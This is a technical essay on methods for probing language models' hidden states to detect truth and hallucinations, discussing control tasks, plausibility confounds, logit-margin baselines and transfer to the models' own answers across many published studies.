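To adapt the test to forced answers, an experimenter randomly labels each answer word "right" or "wrong" and trains a new probe on the same states. This requires many answer words that recur in both training and test data. With only 911 and 999, if the two get different labels, the new probe only has to tell the tokens apart, which it can learn to do perfectly. A probe with 0.90 accuracy on the real labels would then have a selectivity of −0.10, even on balanced data where the token alone doesn't predict whether the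 answer is right.

The opposite problem arises when most test answers don't appear in the training set. Because the labels are random, a probe's expected accuracy on those words is no better than chance. If 30% of the test answers also occur in training, the highest expected accuracy on the control task is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65. Low control accuracy then reflects the choice of test words, not a limited capacity to memorise.

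Hewitt and Liang's method tests how much a probe could memorise, and the token-only baseline tests whether memorising would help on the real labels. Low selectivity is a serious warning if an answer word such as "drive" is usually right, but it matters much less if every answer word is right half the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts label controls to the shortcut mentioned earlier, a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. In both cases, selectivity is the difference in AUROC between the original and control labels.

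For forced answers, the second control would shuffle labels separately among the "drive" runs and the "walk" runs. In the earlier example, 80% of the "drive" answers would still be labelled right, but the labels would no longer depend on the questions. A probe can still score about 0.80 by recognising the word, so only a higher score with the real labels would indicate that it uses more than the word.

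Marín writes that his neutral questions follow Hewitt and Liang, but the two controls measure different things. Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the hidden states and changes the labels to measure the probe's capacity. Marín's neutral questions produce new hidden states to measure what the forced answers and the format contribute. A linear probe with excellent selectivity can still fail the neutral-question test if all the right answers share a simple feature such as caution.

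### Shuffled labels and leakage

Shuffling the labels breaks any connection between them and the forced answers. The experimenter repeats the entire procedure, including the training and the choice of layer, for each of many shuffles. The shuffled scores should centre on chance, and their spread shows how large a score luck alone could produce. If none of 100 shuffled scores reaches the real score, the usual estimate of the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

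With matched pairs, the experimenter should toss a coin for each question to decide whether to swap its two labels, so that every question still has one "right" and one "wrong" run. Shuffling all the rows freely would break this pairing and could hide a leak, such as the one described earlier, in which subtracting each question's average makes its two states exact opposites. Swapping labels within pairs reveals this leak as accuracy far above 50%. After a free shuffle, a question's two labels are no longer reliably opposite, so accuracy returns to about 50% even though the leak is still there.

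Choosing the best layer again in each shuffled run corrects for the inflation that comes from reporting only the best layer. With 600 independent test states, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the highest accuracy among 40 independent layers would average about 0.54 without any real signal. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the true figure is lower, and the shuffled runs provide a direct estimate of it.

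Chance performance with shuffled labels doesn't show which signal the probe uses with the real labels. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to truth, but also their links to the answer word, its style and its plausibility. A probe that only recognises the word "drive" would therefore pass this check. The shuffled-label control in Magata and Shimomura's study, which also hashed the answers, has the same limit.

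*ROM* (2026) studied models that continue reasoning after they have found an answer. Probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states identified the relevant boundaries in the reasoning with 84.6% to 86.4% accuracy under controls for position and vocabulary, and performance fell to chance when the boundaries were permuted. But a classifier using only single words and word pairs reached 63.4%, so wording carried information about the label that the permutation test did not reveal.

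Tran used shuffled labels to test whether the probe's score would rise even if the probe hadn't been trained on correctness. For Qwen2.5-7B, 100 probes trained on shuffled labels gave changes near zero, while the real probe's score rose by 0.383. For Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, between 29% and 59% of the shuffled probes matched or exceeded the real probe's result when the user simply asked again.

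The original result was a positive change in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but Tran had applied each probe to later answers to the same questions it was trained on. On held-out questions, the change was still clearly positive for Qwen2.5-7B (0.321) and Llama-3-8B (0.201), but close to zero for Qwen2-7B and negative for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed with the answer.

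## Separating truth from plausibility

A probe can pass the token and wording checks without detecting truth. Once the answer tokens are balanced, a linear probe can succeed only by using the pairing of question and answer. But it may be separating pairings by the probability the model assigns to the answer, not by whether the answer is true. Language models give many true answers a high probability, so a probe that measures only this probability will rank most right answers above most wrong ones.

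Truth and plausibility signals disagree when a model expects a wrong answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Gemma 2 9B. For the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", the model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. A truth probe should score "Volvo" above "BMW", and a plausibility probe should do the reverse.

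### Scoring the unusual pairings

An experimenter can separate the signals by sorting the forced answers both by whether they are true and by whether the model assigns them a high probability. Suppose there are 100 true answers and 100 false ones, and two probes each classify 180 of the 200 correctly.

| Forced answer | Rows | Truth probe, correct | Plausibility probe, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
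| True and likely | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| True but unlikely | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| False but likely | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| False and unlikely | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| All | 200 | 180 | 180 |

Both probes have an accuracy of 0.90. The plausibility probe labels every likely answer true, which is correct for 180 rows and wrong for the other 20. On those 20 rows, the truth probe still scores 0.90 and the plausibility probe scores zero.

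Many probes probably use both truth and plausibility, and the average score in each cell shows how much each one matters. Suppose a probe's scores average 2 for likely true answers, −1 for unlikely true answers, 1 for likely false answers and −2 for unlikely false answers. True answers then average 0.5 and false ones −0.5, a difference of 1. Likely answers average 1.5 and unlikely ones −1.5, a difference of 3, so plausibility affects this probe's score three times as much as truth does.

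With matched pairs of single-token answers, the sorting needs no extra runs. The model's output at the end of the question already contains the probability of both answers, so the experimenter only has to set aside the questions on which the wrong answer is more probable. The sorting is harder with longer answers because their probability depends on their wording. For example, Gemma gives "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero, although it is as correct as "Volvo".

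Success on the unusual pairs is easier to interpret than failure. A model may assign a wrong answer a higher probability because it never learned the right one, and then even a perfect truth probe would have nothing to detect. The most useful cases are false answers that have a high probability even though the model has learned the fact, and negation can produce them. Marks and Tegmark found that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. Across their statements about cities, truth and log-probability correlated at 0.85 when the statements were affirmative and −0.63 when they were negated.

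In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms and asked models whether each conclusion follows from its two premises. The syllogisms cover all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments and plausible or implausible conclusions. A conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world, so the design separates logical validity from factual truth. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct when it answered without written reasoning.

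| Syllogism | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

A test with only the two easy cells would have averaged 99%, but the two harder cells average 64%. Written reasoning raised the harder two to 93.1% and 86.6%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared directions in the hidden states. They subtracted the average state for "invalid" from the average state for "valid", and did the same for "false" and "true" in a separate task. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64, while two control concepts scored between −0.17 and 0.13 against the validity direction. However, they grouped the states by the model's own verdicts, which were already biased, so some of the similarity could come from the grouping. If the four cells are equally large, about 68% of the syllogisms that Qwen2.5 called valid have a true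 conclusion, versus 33% of those it called invalid.

Research on grammar suggests that probes don't always depend on plausibility. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a regression recovered much of a text's log-probability from the hidden states, so the information was available to a probe. But the grammar probes' scores correlated only moderately with log-probability. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on sentences with sensible content lost only 1.06 percentage points of accuracy on average when tested on implausible ones. Grammar may be easier to separate from plausibility than factual truth is, so studies of facts still need the test.

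### A test with merely likely text

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test for this confound in 2023. They collected 10,000 texts that state no fact, each ending in the token that LLaMA-13B ranked either most likely or 100th most likely. They trained probes to tell these two cases apart, then applied the probes to true and false statements.

If true text differed from false text in the same way that likely text differs from unlikely text, these probes should have classified the statements well. They were accurate on some datasets, such as the statements about Spanish words, where the true answer is usually also the probable one. They did worse than chance on others, particularly those where true statements tend to be improbable. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

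The result shows that a likelihood probe detects truth poorly, but a probe trained on true and false statements could still use likelihood as well as truth. Applying the truth probe to the likely and unlikely texts would help test this. If it ignores likelihood, it should separate them no better than chance, since none of them states a fact.

Their other transfer results address this more directly. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets, largely because the probes did better on negated Spanish statements. Truth correlates with probability in opposite directions for the two kinds of training statement, so a probe can't classify both by scoring likely text higher.

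Marks and Tegmark also added probe directions to the hidden states of false Spanish statements and measured whether the model then labeled them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from the likely-text data scored 0.70, and one from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85. They suggest that the likely-text direction worked so well because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish statements. So even a direction that changes the model's output may represent plausibility rather than truth.

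The toy transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues studied gives some reason to expect a difference. It memorised facts within a few training steps, but true and false statements became linearly separable only later. A model can therefore predict right answers before a linear probe can tell them from wrong ones. However, the "true" answer in that setup is also the frequent one, so the separation could reflect truth or frequency.

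### The logit margin as a baseline

If a probe succeeds, the next step is to check whether the model's output already contains the same information. The logit margin requires no training, and an experimenter can compute its AUROC on the rows used to evaluate the probe.

Two margins are useful. The expectation margin is the score for 911 minus the score for 999 at the end of the question. It measures which answer is more likely under the model, so it is the direct test for plausibility. The verdict margin is the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" after the experimenter asks whether a given answer is correct. The verdict may be right even when the more likely answer is wrong. This margin tests whether the information can be obtained without hidden states.

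Villuri, Shaik and Doboli compare a probe with the verdict margin in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. In their main task, they gave a model a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The candidate served as the forced answer. They combined 30 logical structures with 20 topics to make 600 problems, and ran each with its true conclusion and with a false one that differed by a single edit, for 1,200 trials. They trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until every structure had been held out once. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3.

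| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing YES or NO | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin, 95% interval | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The smallest model answered YES on all 1,200 trials, but its margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Comparing the probe only with that model's answers would show 0.964 against chance, which might suggest a lot of hidden knowledge, although most of it is in the output scores. At 8B, the probe's advantage is less than 0.01.

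Text alone does not explain the probe's success. Word overlap between the candidate and the premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642, but these baselines underestimate how informative the candidate is. When Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the candidate without any premises, it scored 0.817. It scored 0.828 with premises from a different problem and 0.962 with the right premises.

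How much the premises help depends on the edit that made the conclusion false. For negated conclusions, a probe without the premises scored 0.933, presumably because the negated sentences sounded less natural. This matters for the main result because 527 of its 600 false conclusions reverse a sentence's polarity, for example by adding or removing "not". When the edit swapped the roles in a sentence but kept the same words, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. On all 73 false conclusions that used essentially the same words as the true ones, the full probe scored 0.897.

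These same-word foils control for vocabulary and for most of a sentence's plausibility on its own, but not for its plausibility given the premises. If the premises say that the application builds and the module passes its tests, a model probably assigns a lower probability to a conclusion that swaps the application and the module than to the true one. Villuri and colleagues do not report each candidate's probability given its premises. Matching true and false candidates on that probability would be a stricter test.

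In the ant-on-a-grid task described earlier, a candidate's own plausibility gives no clue to whether it is correct, because each wrong position is the right one for another path. The smallest model again answered YES every time, but the probe outperformed the margin on short paths. Both were close to chance on long ones.

The short-path result could still come from a probe merely detecting repeated numbers. After "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", the right position is (−3, 2), which repeats both numbers, while a position from another path often won't. Longer paths would weaken this cue because moves in the same direction add up. The candidate-only probe can't measure the cue, which depends on both the path and the position, but a baseline that counts the numbers they share would.

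### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three possible causes.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks the cases well, but favours the same answer almost every time | ranks the cases well | a new cutoff for the margin |
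| Concealed | near chance | ranks the cases well | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | neither |

The 0.6B model is mainly miscalibrated. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even invalid conclusions scored higher for YES than for NO. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cutoff on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Showing the model four worked examples raised accuracy similarly, to 81.9%. The examples moved the average margin to 0.01 standard deviations above zero but barely changed the margin's AUROC, from 0.880 to 0.893.

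The probe's remaining advantage of 0.076 is the concealed part, so a model can fit two diagnoses at once. The table describes the extremes. On the ant's long paths, the diagnosis is absence, but this only means that a linear probe found almost nothing at the positions tested. The information could still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The margin can also mislead if the model uses the answer format incorrectly. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters. An experimenter who tested only this format could wrongly conclude that the model's output contained no usable verdict. Computing the margin with several formats and checking for AUROCs well below 0.5 can help prevent this mistake.

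A small gap between the probe and the margin baseline doesn't show whether the model detects truth or plausibility. The verdict may also depend on plausibility, as it did for the syllogisms whose conclusions were true but didn't follow from the premises. A study needs both the margin baseline and the two-by-two design because they test different things.

### More knowledge in the states than in the output

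Gekhman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about hidden knowledge. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions that ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, and sampled another 1,000. For 64% of the questions, the model did not produce the reference answer, so they added it. They used a larger language model to label which answers were correct.

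They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a scoring method S, their measure is

K = (pairs in which S ranks the right answer higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

They computed K for a linear probe and for three scores based on the model's output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the model's probability of judging the answer correct. In the Volvo example, two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Answer probability scores the right answer higher in three of those pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

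Across all questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies just under 50% for Mistral. These gaps are relative, so a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50 would be a 40% gap.

The strongest evidence that the probe measures more than plausibility comes from the reference answers that Gekhman and colleagues added. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. A probe that only measured the answer's probability should have placed it near the bottom. Luck is also unlikely to explain most of these cases, because the reference answer had to outrank many wrong ones. For the spouse questions, the evaluation data contain 311,324 wrong answers across the three models, or more than 200 per question on average.

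Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked some very unlikely right answers first, even though its training data could have taught it to prefer likely ones. They used wrong answers that the model had generated itself, because invented ones are often improbable and a probe might then learn likelihood instead of correctness. But every right answer in training came from greedy decoding, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes improbable tokens more common. The right answers were therefore usually likelier than the wrong ones.

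The probe's accuracy could still come partly from distinguishing real people's names from invented ones. When a question asks for someone's spouse, the sampled answer may be an invented person, whereas the reference answer names a real one. The probe could then score the reference answer higher without connecting it to the question. A baseline trained on the answers alone would measure this shortcut.

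### Why the two studies find different gaps

Part of the difference comes from how much room the output scores leave for improvement. Qwen3-8B's margin has an AUROC of 0.980, so even a perfect probe could add only 0.020. The probe reaches 0.989, and this gain of 0.009 looks negligible but is almost half of the possible improvement. Gekhman and colleagues' study uses questions about obscure facts, and its output scores leave much more room.

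The tasks also differ in that the logic problems supply all the necessary information in their premises, while the factual questions require the model to recall it from training. A model might recall enough about Volvo for a probe to recognise the right answer, but not enough to affect its output. Neither study tests this possible explanation.

The choice of output score also matters. P(True) was the best output score for every model and every kind of question, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute Llama's small gap to it. Villuri and colleagues' margin also measures the model's judgment of a proposed answer. A study that compares its probe only with the probability of generating the answer may report knowledge as hidden even though the model would express it when asked whether the answer is correct.

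Miscalibration cannot explain the gap in K. If P(True) is too high by the same amount for every answer to a question, the order of the answers stays the same. The gap therefore resembles Villuri and colleagues' concealed category. But the probe was trained on 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, while the output scores received no training. A small classifier trained on the output scores would show how much of the gap comes from this advantage.

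Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that a probe answered two-choice reasoning questions correctly 72.8% of the time, while Llama-2-7B-Chat itself was right 50.9% of the time. They trained one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the model's choice, both from the same hidden states. When the two probes' scores for a question disagreed, the model often answered wrongly, and they attribute the accuracy gap to this misalignment.

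An accuracy of 50.9% could reflect miscalibration, so the margin's AUROC would be a better comparison. Park and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the prompt format with the most balanced answers and repeating the experiments with the options in a different order. They also used the probes to adjust the model's hidden states. This raised accuracy on the reasoning questions to 70.8% with probes trained on similar questions, but only to 54.0% with probes trained on general-knowledge questions, so much of the gain may come from learning the particular tasks.

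### Recall without truth

A wrong answer can also be plausible because the model associates it strongly with the subject of the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago." Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often occurs with Chicago in text. The paper calls such errors associated hallucinations. If a model knows nothing about a person and names a random city, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

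Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output changed. They classified a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of LLaMA-3-8B's answers to 12,293 prompts, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated ones. They trained separate classifiers to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives their AUROC.

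| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The unassociated errors mostly concern obscure subjects, and popularity alone predicts them almost as well as the hidden state does. Neither popularity nor probability distinguishes the associated errors from correct answers, so comparing these two groups comes close to holding plausibility constant. The probe's score drops sharply in this comparison. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

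The remaining AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, but a probe could reach it by detecting the strength of the association rather than whether the answer is true. By definition, every associated error has a larger output change than the average correct answer. If half of the correct answers fall below that average and the rest are distributed like the associated errors, ranking by output change alone would give an AUROC of 0.75.

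This finding doesn't contradict Gekhman and colleagues' result. They compared different answers to the same question after the model had processed each one, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, using states from just before the model answered. A model's states may indicate that "Honolulu" is the better answer after it has processed each city, yet show no sign of error when it is about to write "Chicago".

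In a forced-answer experiment, "Chicago" is a much better wrong answer than a random city because it is strongly associated with Obama. It belongs in the cell for answers that are false but plausible. An experimenter can find more such answers by sampling a model's mistakes and keeping those that depend heavily on the subject's name.

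## Testing the probe on answers the model wrote itself

Researchers usually study forced answers to learn about a model's own mistakes. They may learn little about those mistakes from a probe that separates 911 from 999 after "In the US, dial:". If the model gives 999 a probability of 0.001, it would write 999 about once in a thousand attempts, so half of the probe's training data consists of states that rarely occur when the model writes freely.

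The mistakes a model makes itself differ from forced ones in two ways. First, the model assigned them high probability. With greedy decoding, every answer starts with the model's most probable token, whether right or wrong, so a probe that relies on plausibility loses much of its signal. Second, mistakes cluster on hard questions, whereas in matched pairs every question has one right and one wrong answer. A probe trained on generated answers can therefore succeed by recognising hard questions.

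An experimenter can measure how much of a probe's success carries over with a transfer test:

1. Train the probe on forced answers, then freeze its weights, layer and cutoff.
2. Sample several answers to each of a set of new questions, and record the state at the same kind of position as in training.
3. Have people, or a separate language model that sees the reference answer, label each sampled answer.
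4. Score the frozen probe on these answers, along with a text-only and a question-only baseline trained on generated answers to other questions.
5. Train a second probe on generated answers to those other questions, and score it on the same test answers.

The second probe helps explain why the frozen probe fails. If the frozen probe scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.90, the states contain a useful signal that the frozen probe did not learn from the forced answers. If both score 0.60, the states contain little signal that a linear probe can find.

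Sampling several answers per question also lets the experimenter compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Like matched pairs, this controls for question difficulty, but the wrong answers are ones the model itself produced. However, it only works for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

### From inserted errors to natural ones

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues ran an early version of this test. Llama-2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from lists of attributes. Three annotators then marked the natural errors, meaning the parts of each response that the source did not support.

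The inserted errors came from human-written texts. People had edited the summaries directly, but for the other two tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues left the response unchanged and edited the source until it no longer supported the response. The table shows the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for each combination of training and test errors.

| Task | Natural to natural | Inserted to natural | Natural to inserted | Inserted to inserted | Random flags, natural errors |
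|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The last column matters because a detector with no skill can still have a high F1. If it flags every response, its recall is 1 and its precision is the share r of responses with errors, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r). About 54% of the restaurant descriptions contained an error, which gives 0.70. The probe trained on inserted errors was almost perfect at detecting errors of the same kind. On the model's own errors, it did no better than random flagging in the restaurant descriptions and only slightly better in the conversations. It was clearly above chance only in the summaries.

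Probes trained on natural errors transferred well to inserted errors for conversations and restaurants. They must have picked up something that inserted errors also contain, while probes trained on inserted errors may have relied on an easier cue that natural errors lack.

F1 also depends on the cutoff. A probe that still ranks responses well but scores them all lower than in training would flag too few and get a low F1. This may have contributed to the F1 of 0.17 on summaries, where the annotation rules also differed between the two sets. CH-Wang and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would show whether the probe still ranked the responses well.

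### More realistic false statements

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 experiments and did find a shifted cutoff. The original training data are template statements, and the false ones were made by swapping in a random value. Some of these are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." The test data include 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7B wrote and three people checked.

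On sentences the model wrote itself, a classifier that used the last layer had an AUROC of 0.77 but an accuracy of only 0.64 at the usual cutoff of 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.89 increased accuracy to 0.73. The classifier still often ranked true sentences above false ones, but it gave too many sentences a high probability of being true. That would make sense if it had learned to reject absurd statements, because a model seldom writes them.

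Servedio and colleagues then built two harder datasets. For the first, they kept the templates but chose false values that were about as likely under the model as the true one. Each false statement's perplexity had to be less than 10% above that of the true statement. They also dropped facts that the model seemed not to have learned.

For the second dataset, they sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and had GPT-4o mini compare them with the reference answers. They kept a question only if close to half of its answers were correct. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers on layer 16 of Llama-2 7B. Every classifier was tested on topics or question sources that were not in its training data.

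| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random false values | Random false values | 0.83 |
| Random false values | Plausible false values | 0.74 |
| Plausible false values | Plausible false values | 0.77 |
| The model's own answers | The model's own answers | 0.59 |

Making the false statements plausible lowered the original classifier's score by 0.09, so it did not rely entirely on those statements being absurd. The drop on the model's own answers was much larger. A classifier trained on the original template statements also generalised poorly to those answers, but the switch from templates can't be the only reason, because a classifier trained on the model's own answers hardly succeeded either.

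The selection of questions makes this an unusually strict test. Each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the probe can't predict the label from the question's difficulty. The model also wrote both kinds of answer at similar rates, so plausibility can't help much. Without much help from either cue, the probe's accuracy on Llama-2 7B is 0.09 above chance.

Other features of the design may have lowered the score. The dataset keeps the answers but not the questions, so the model apparently processed each answer without the question that prompted it. Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked answers to the same question better than the model's output did, included the question before each answer. GPT-4o mini may also have mislabelled some answers, and OPT-6.7B and Llama-2 7B are both old and small.

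### When difficulty predicts the label

Most studies of generated answers don't balance right and wrong answers within each question, so differences in question difficulty can inflate their results. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly, but only 30 of 100 hard ones. A classifier that recognises hard questions and ignores the answers would have an AUROC of about 0.81. If a right answer and a wrong answer are drawn at random, there is a 66% chance that the right one comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question, and the classifier ranks these pairs correctly. There is a 31% chance that both come from the same kind of question, and the classifier gives these pairs tied scores, which count as half.

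In the free-generation experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the models wrote the conclusion of a logic problem instead of judging a given one. Two other language models labelled the results and agreed in at least 99% of cases. For the 4B model, a baseline classifier using ten features of the visible answer's length, format and completeness outperformed the probe on hidden states.

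| Labels | Ten text features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language-model judges, strict | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Language-model judges, lenient | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the hidden states to the ten features brought no improvement. Villuri and colleagues explain that the models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so a reader could see the failure without checking the logic. The features would be less useful for a model whose wrong conclusions are complete and fluent. The lack of improvement is also weak evidence that the hidden states add nothing useful if there were few correct answers to learn from. Under strict judging, 5.5% of the answers were correct, which would be 33 answers if the experiment used all 600 problems.

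The keyword rule counted 15.7% of the answers as strictly correct, almost three times as many as the judges did. This kind of rule marks an answer correct if it shares enough words with the reference, which is more likely when the answer is long. A probe that detects length can therefore predict the label without any information about the logic. Testing on new problems doesn't reveal this, because the same rule labels those too.

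In transfer tests using hidden states from before the model had written anything, a baseline with four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe. Villuri and colleagues conclude that an experiment of this kind can't show what the hidden states contain, not that the states are empty. They therefore turned to the task of judging given conclusions.

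### Before and after the answer

Comparing a probe's performance on the states before and after an answer shows what the probe gains from the answer itself. The state before the answer can often predict the label when the model generated the answer, though it can't in a matched pair.

Singh (2026) made this comparison in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, using English, Hindi and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) questions about a given passage. The English results are the most reliable because right answers were rare in the other languages. Mistral-7B answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly. The table shows the AUROC of linear probes at the last prompt token and the last answer token.

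| Model, English questions | Right answers | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 0.769 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 0.771 | 0.837 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | 0.755 | 0.894 |

Most of the gain over chance is already there before the first word of the answer, so reporting only the last column could make it seem that the model recognises its own errors. Reporting the best of about 30 layers inflates both columns slightly.

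The increase after the answer may come partly from the labels. Singh counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference gave an F1 of at least 0.5. If the reference has two words and the model writes seven, including both of them, precision is 2/7 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.44 and the answer counts as a hallucination. A probe at the end of the answer could predict such labels from the answer's length. The rule may also explain some of the poor Hindi results, since a correct answer in English would share no words with a Hindi reference.

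A probe that scores high before the answer may be detecting more than difficulty. With greedy decoding, which Singh used, the state at the end of the prompt determines the first token of the answer. That state may therefore also contain information about which answer the model is about to give and how much more likely it is than the alternatives. A baseline that uses only the question text can help separate this information from difficulty, because the text shows how hard the question looks but not what this particular model will write.

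Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) obtained a similar result with a stronger detector in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They added a few trainable vectors to the model's input and trained them together with a linear probe, leaving the model unchanged. They tested the detector on trivia, school mathematics and medical questions with three sizes of Qwen3. In eight of the nine combinations of question type and model size, it did better before the answer than an ordinary linear probe did after it.

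That comparison changes both the position and the method. At the position after the answer, the added vectors raised the AUROC by up to 0.113, so they account for some of the advantage. They can also alter what the model computes, for example by making it assess the question, which an ordinary probe can't do. The result shows that an experimenter can predict many errors without seeing the answer. But when Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the subjects and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.63. A general signal that the model had made a mistake should have transferred better.

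Rathmayr and colleagues compared probes at different token positions on RAGTruth and found almost no signal before the answer. The probes scored 0.52 at the end of the prompt, 0.63 to 0.70 at the second-to-last token of the response, and 0.73 to 0.80 on states averaged over the whole response. The score at the end of the prompt is low partly because six different models answered every prompt, so the same prompt often appears with both labels.

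Still, 0.52 is surprisingly low, because the prompt makes the task obvious and a classifier that only recognised the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on the test data. I calculated this from the rates of hallucinated responses in the three equally large tasks, which range from 17.8% to 64.3%. The overall rate is 34.9%, so the third task's rate must be about 22.6%. The low score may be because the 5,000 training responses used to compare positions came mostly from one task. The 0.73 is also a useful baseline for the best probe's overall score of 0.894. That probe averages 0.859 within tasks, where recognising the task doesn't help.

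When a model reasons in writing, "before the answer" also needs a careful definition, because the text may state a result long before the final line. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* cuts the text at the reference number, which lets the label affect the probe's input. Dropping every response that has already stated an answer, right or wrong, avoids this, but the remaining responses may come from unusually hard problems.

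### A second model as the reader

In a forced-answer experiment, a model reads an answer it did not choose. The same is true when a second model reads answers the first model wrote. If a probe on the second model's states detects errors in those answers, it can't be using information found only in the first model's states, such as how uncertain that model was.

Two studies from 2026 tested such readers, called observers in both papers. Rathmayr and colleagues used observers for all their RAGTruth probes, and the AUROC was only 0.015 higher with a 14B observer than with a 3B one. They present observer probing as new, but in 2023 CH-Wang and colleagues had already fed Llama-2 13B's responses to the 7B and 70B versions and found no significant difference in detection between the sizes.

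A probe on the observer also did better than a prompt asking the observer whether the response contained anything unsupported, which had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled responses, while the question was a single untuned prompt. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on a writer's own states under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether the writer has an advantage over the observer.

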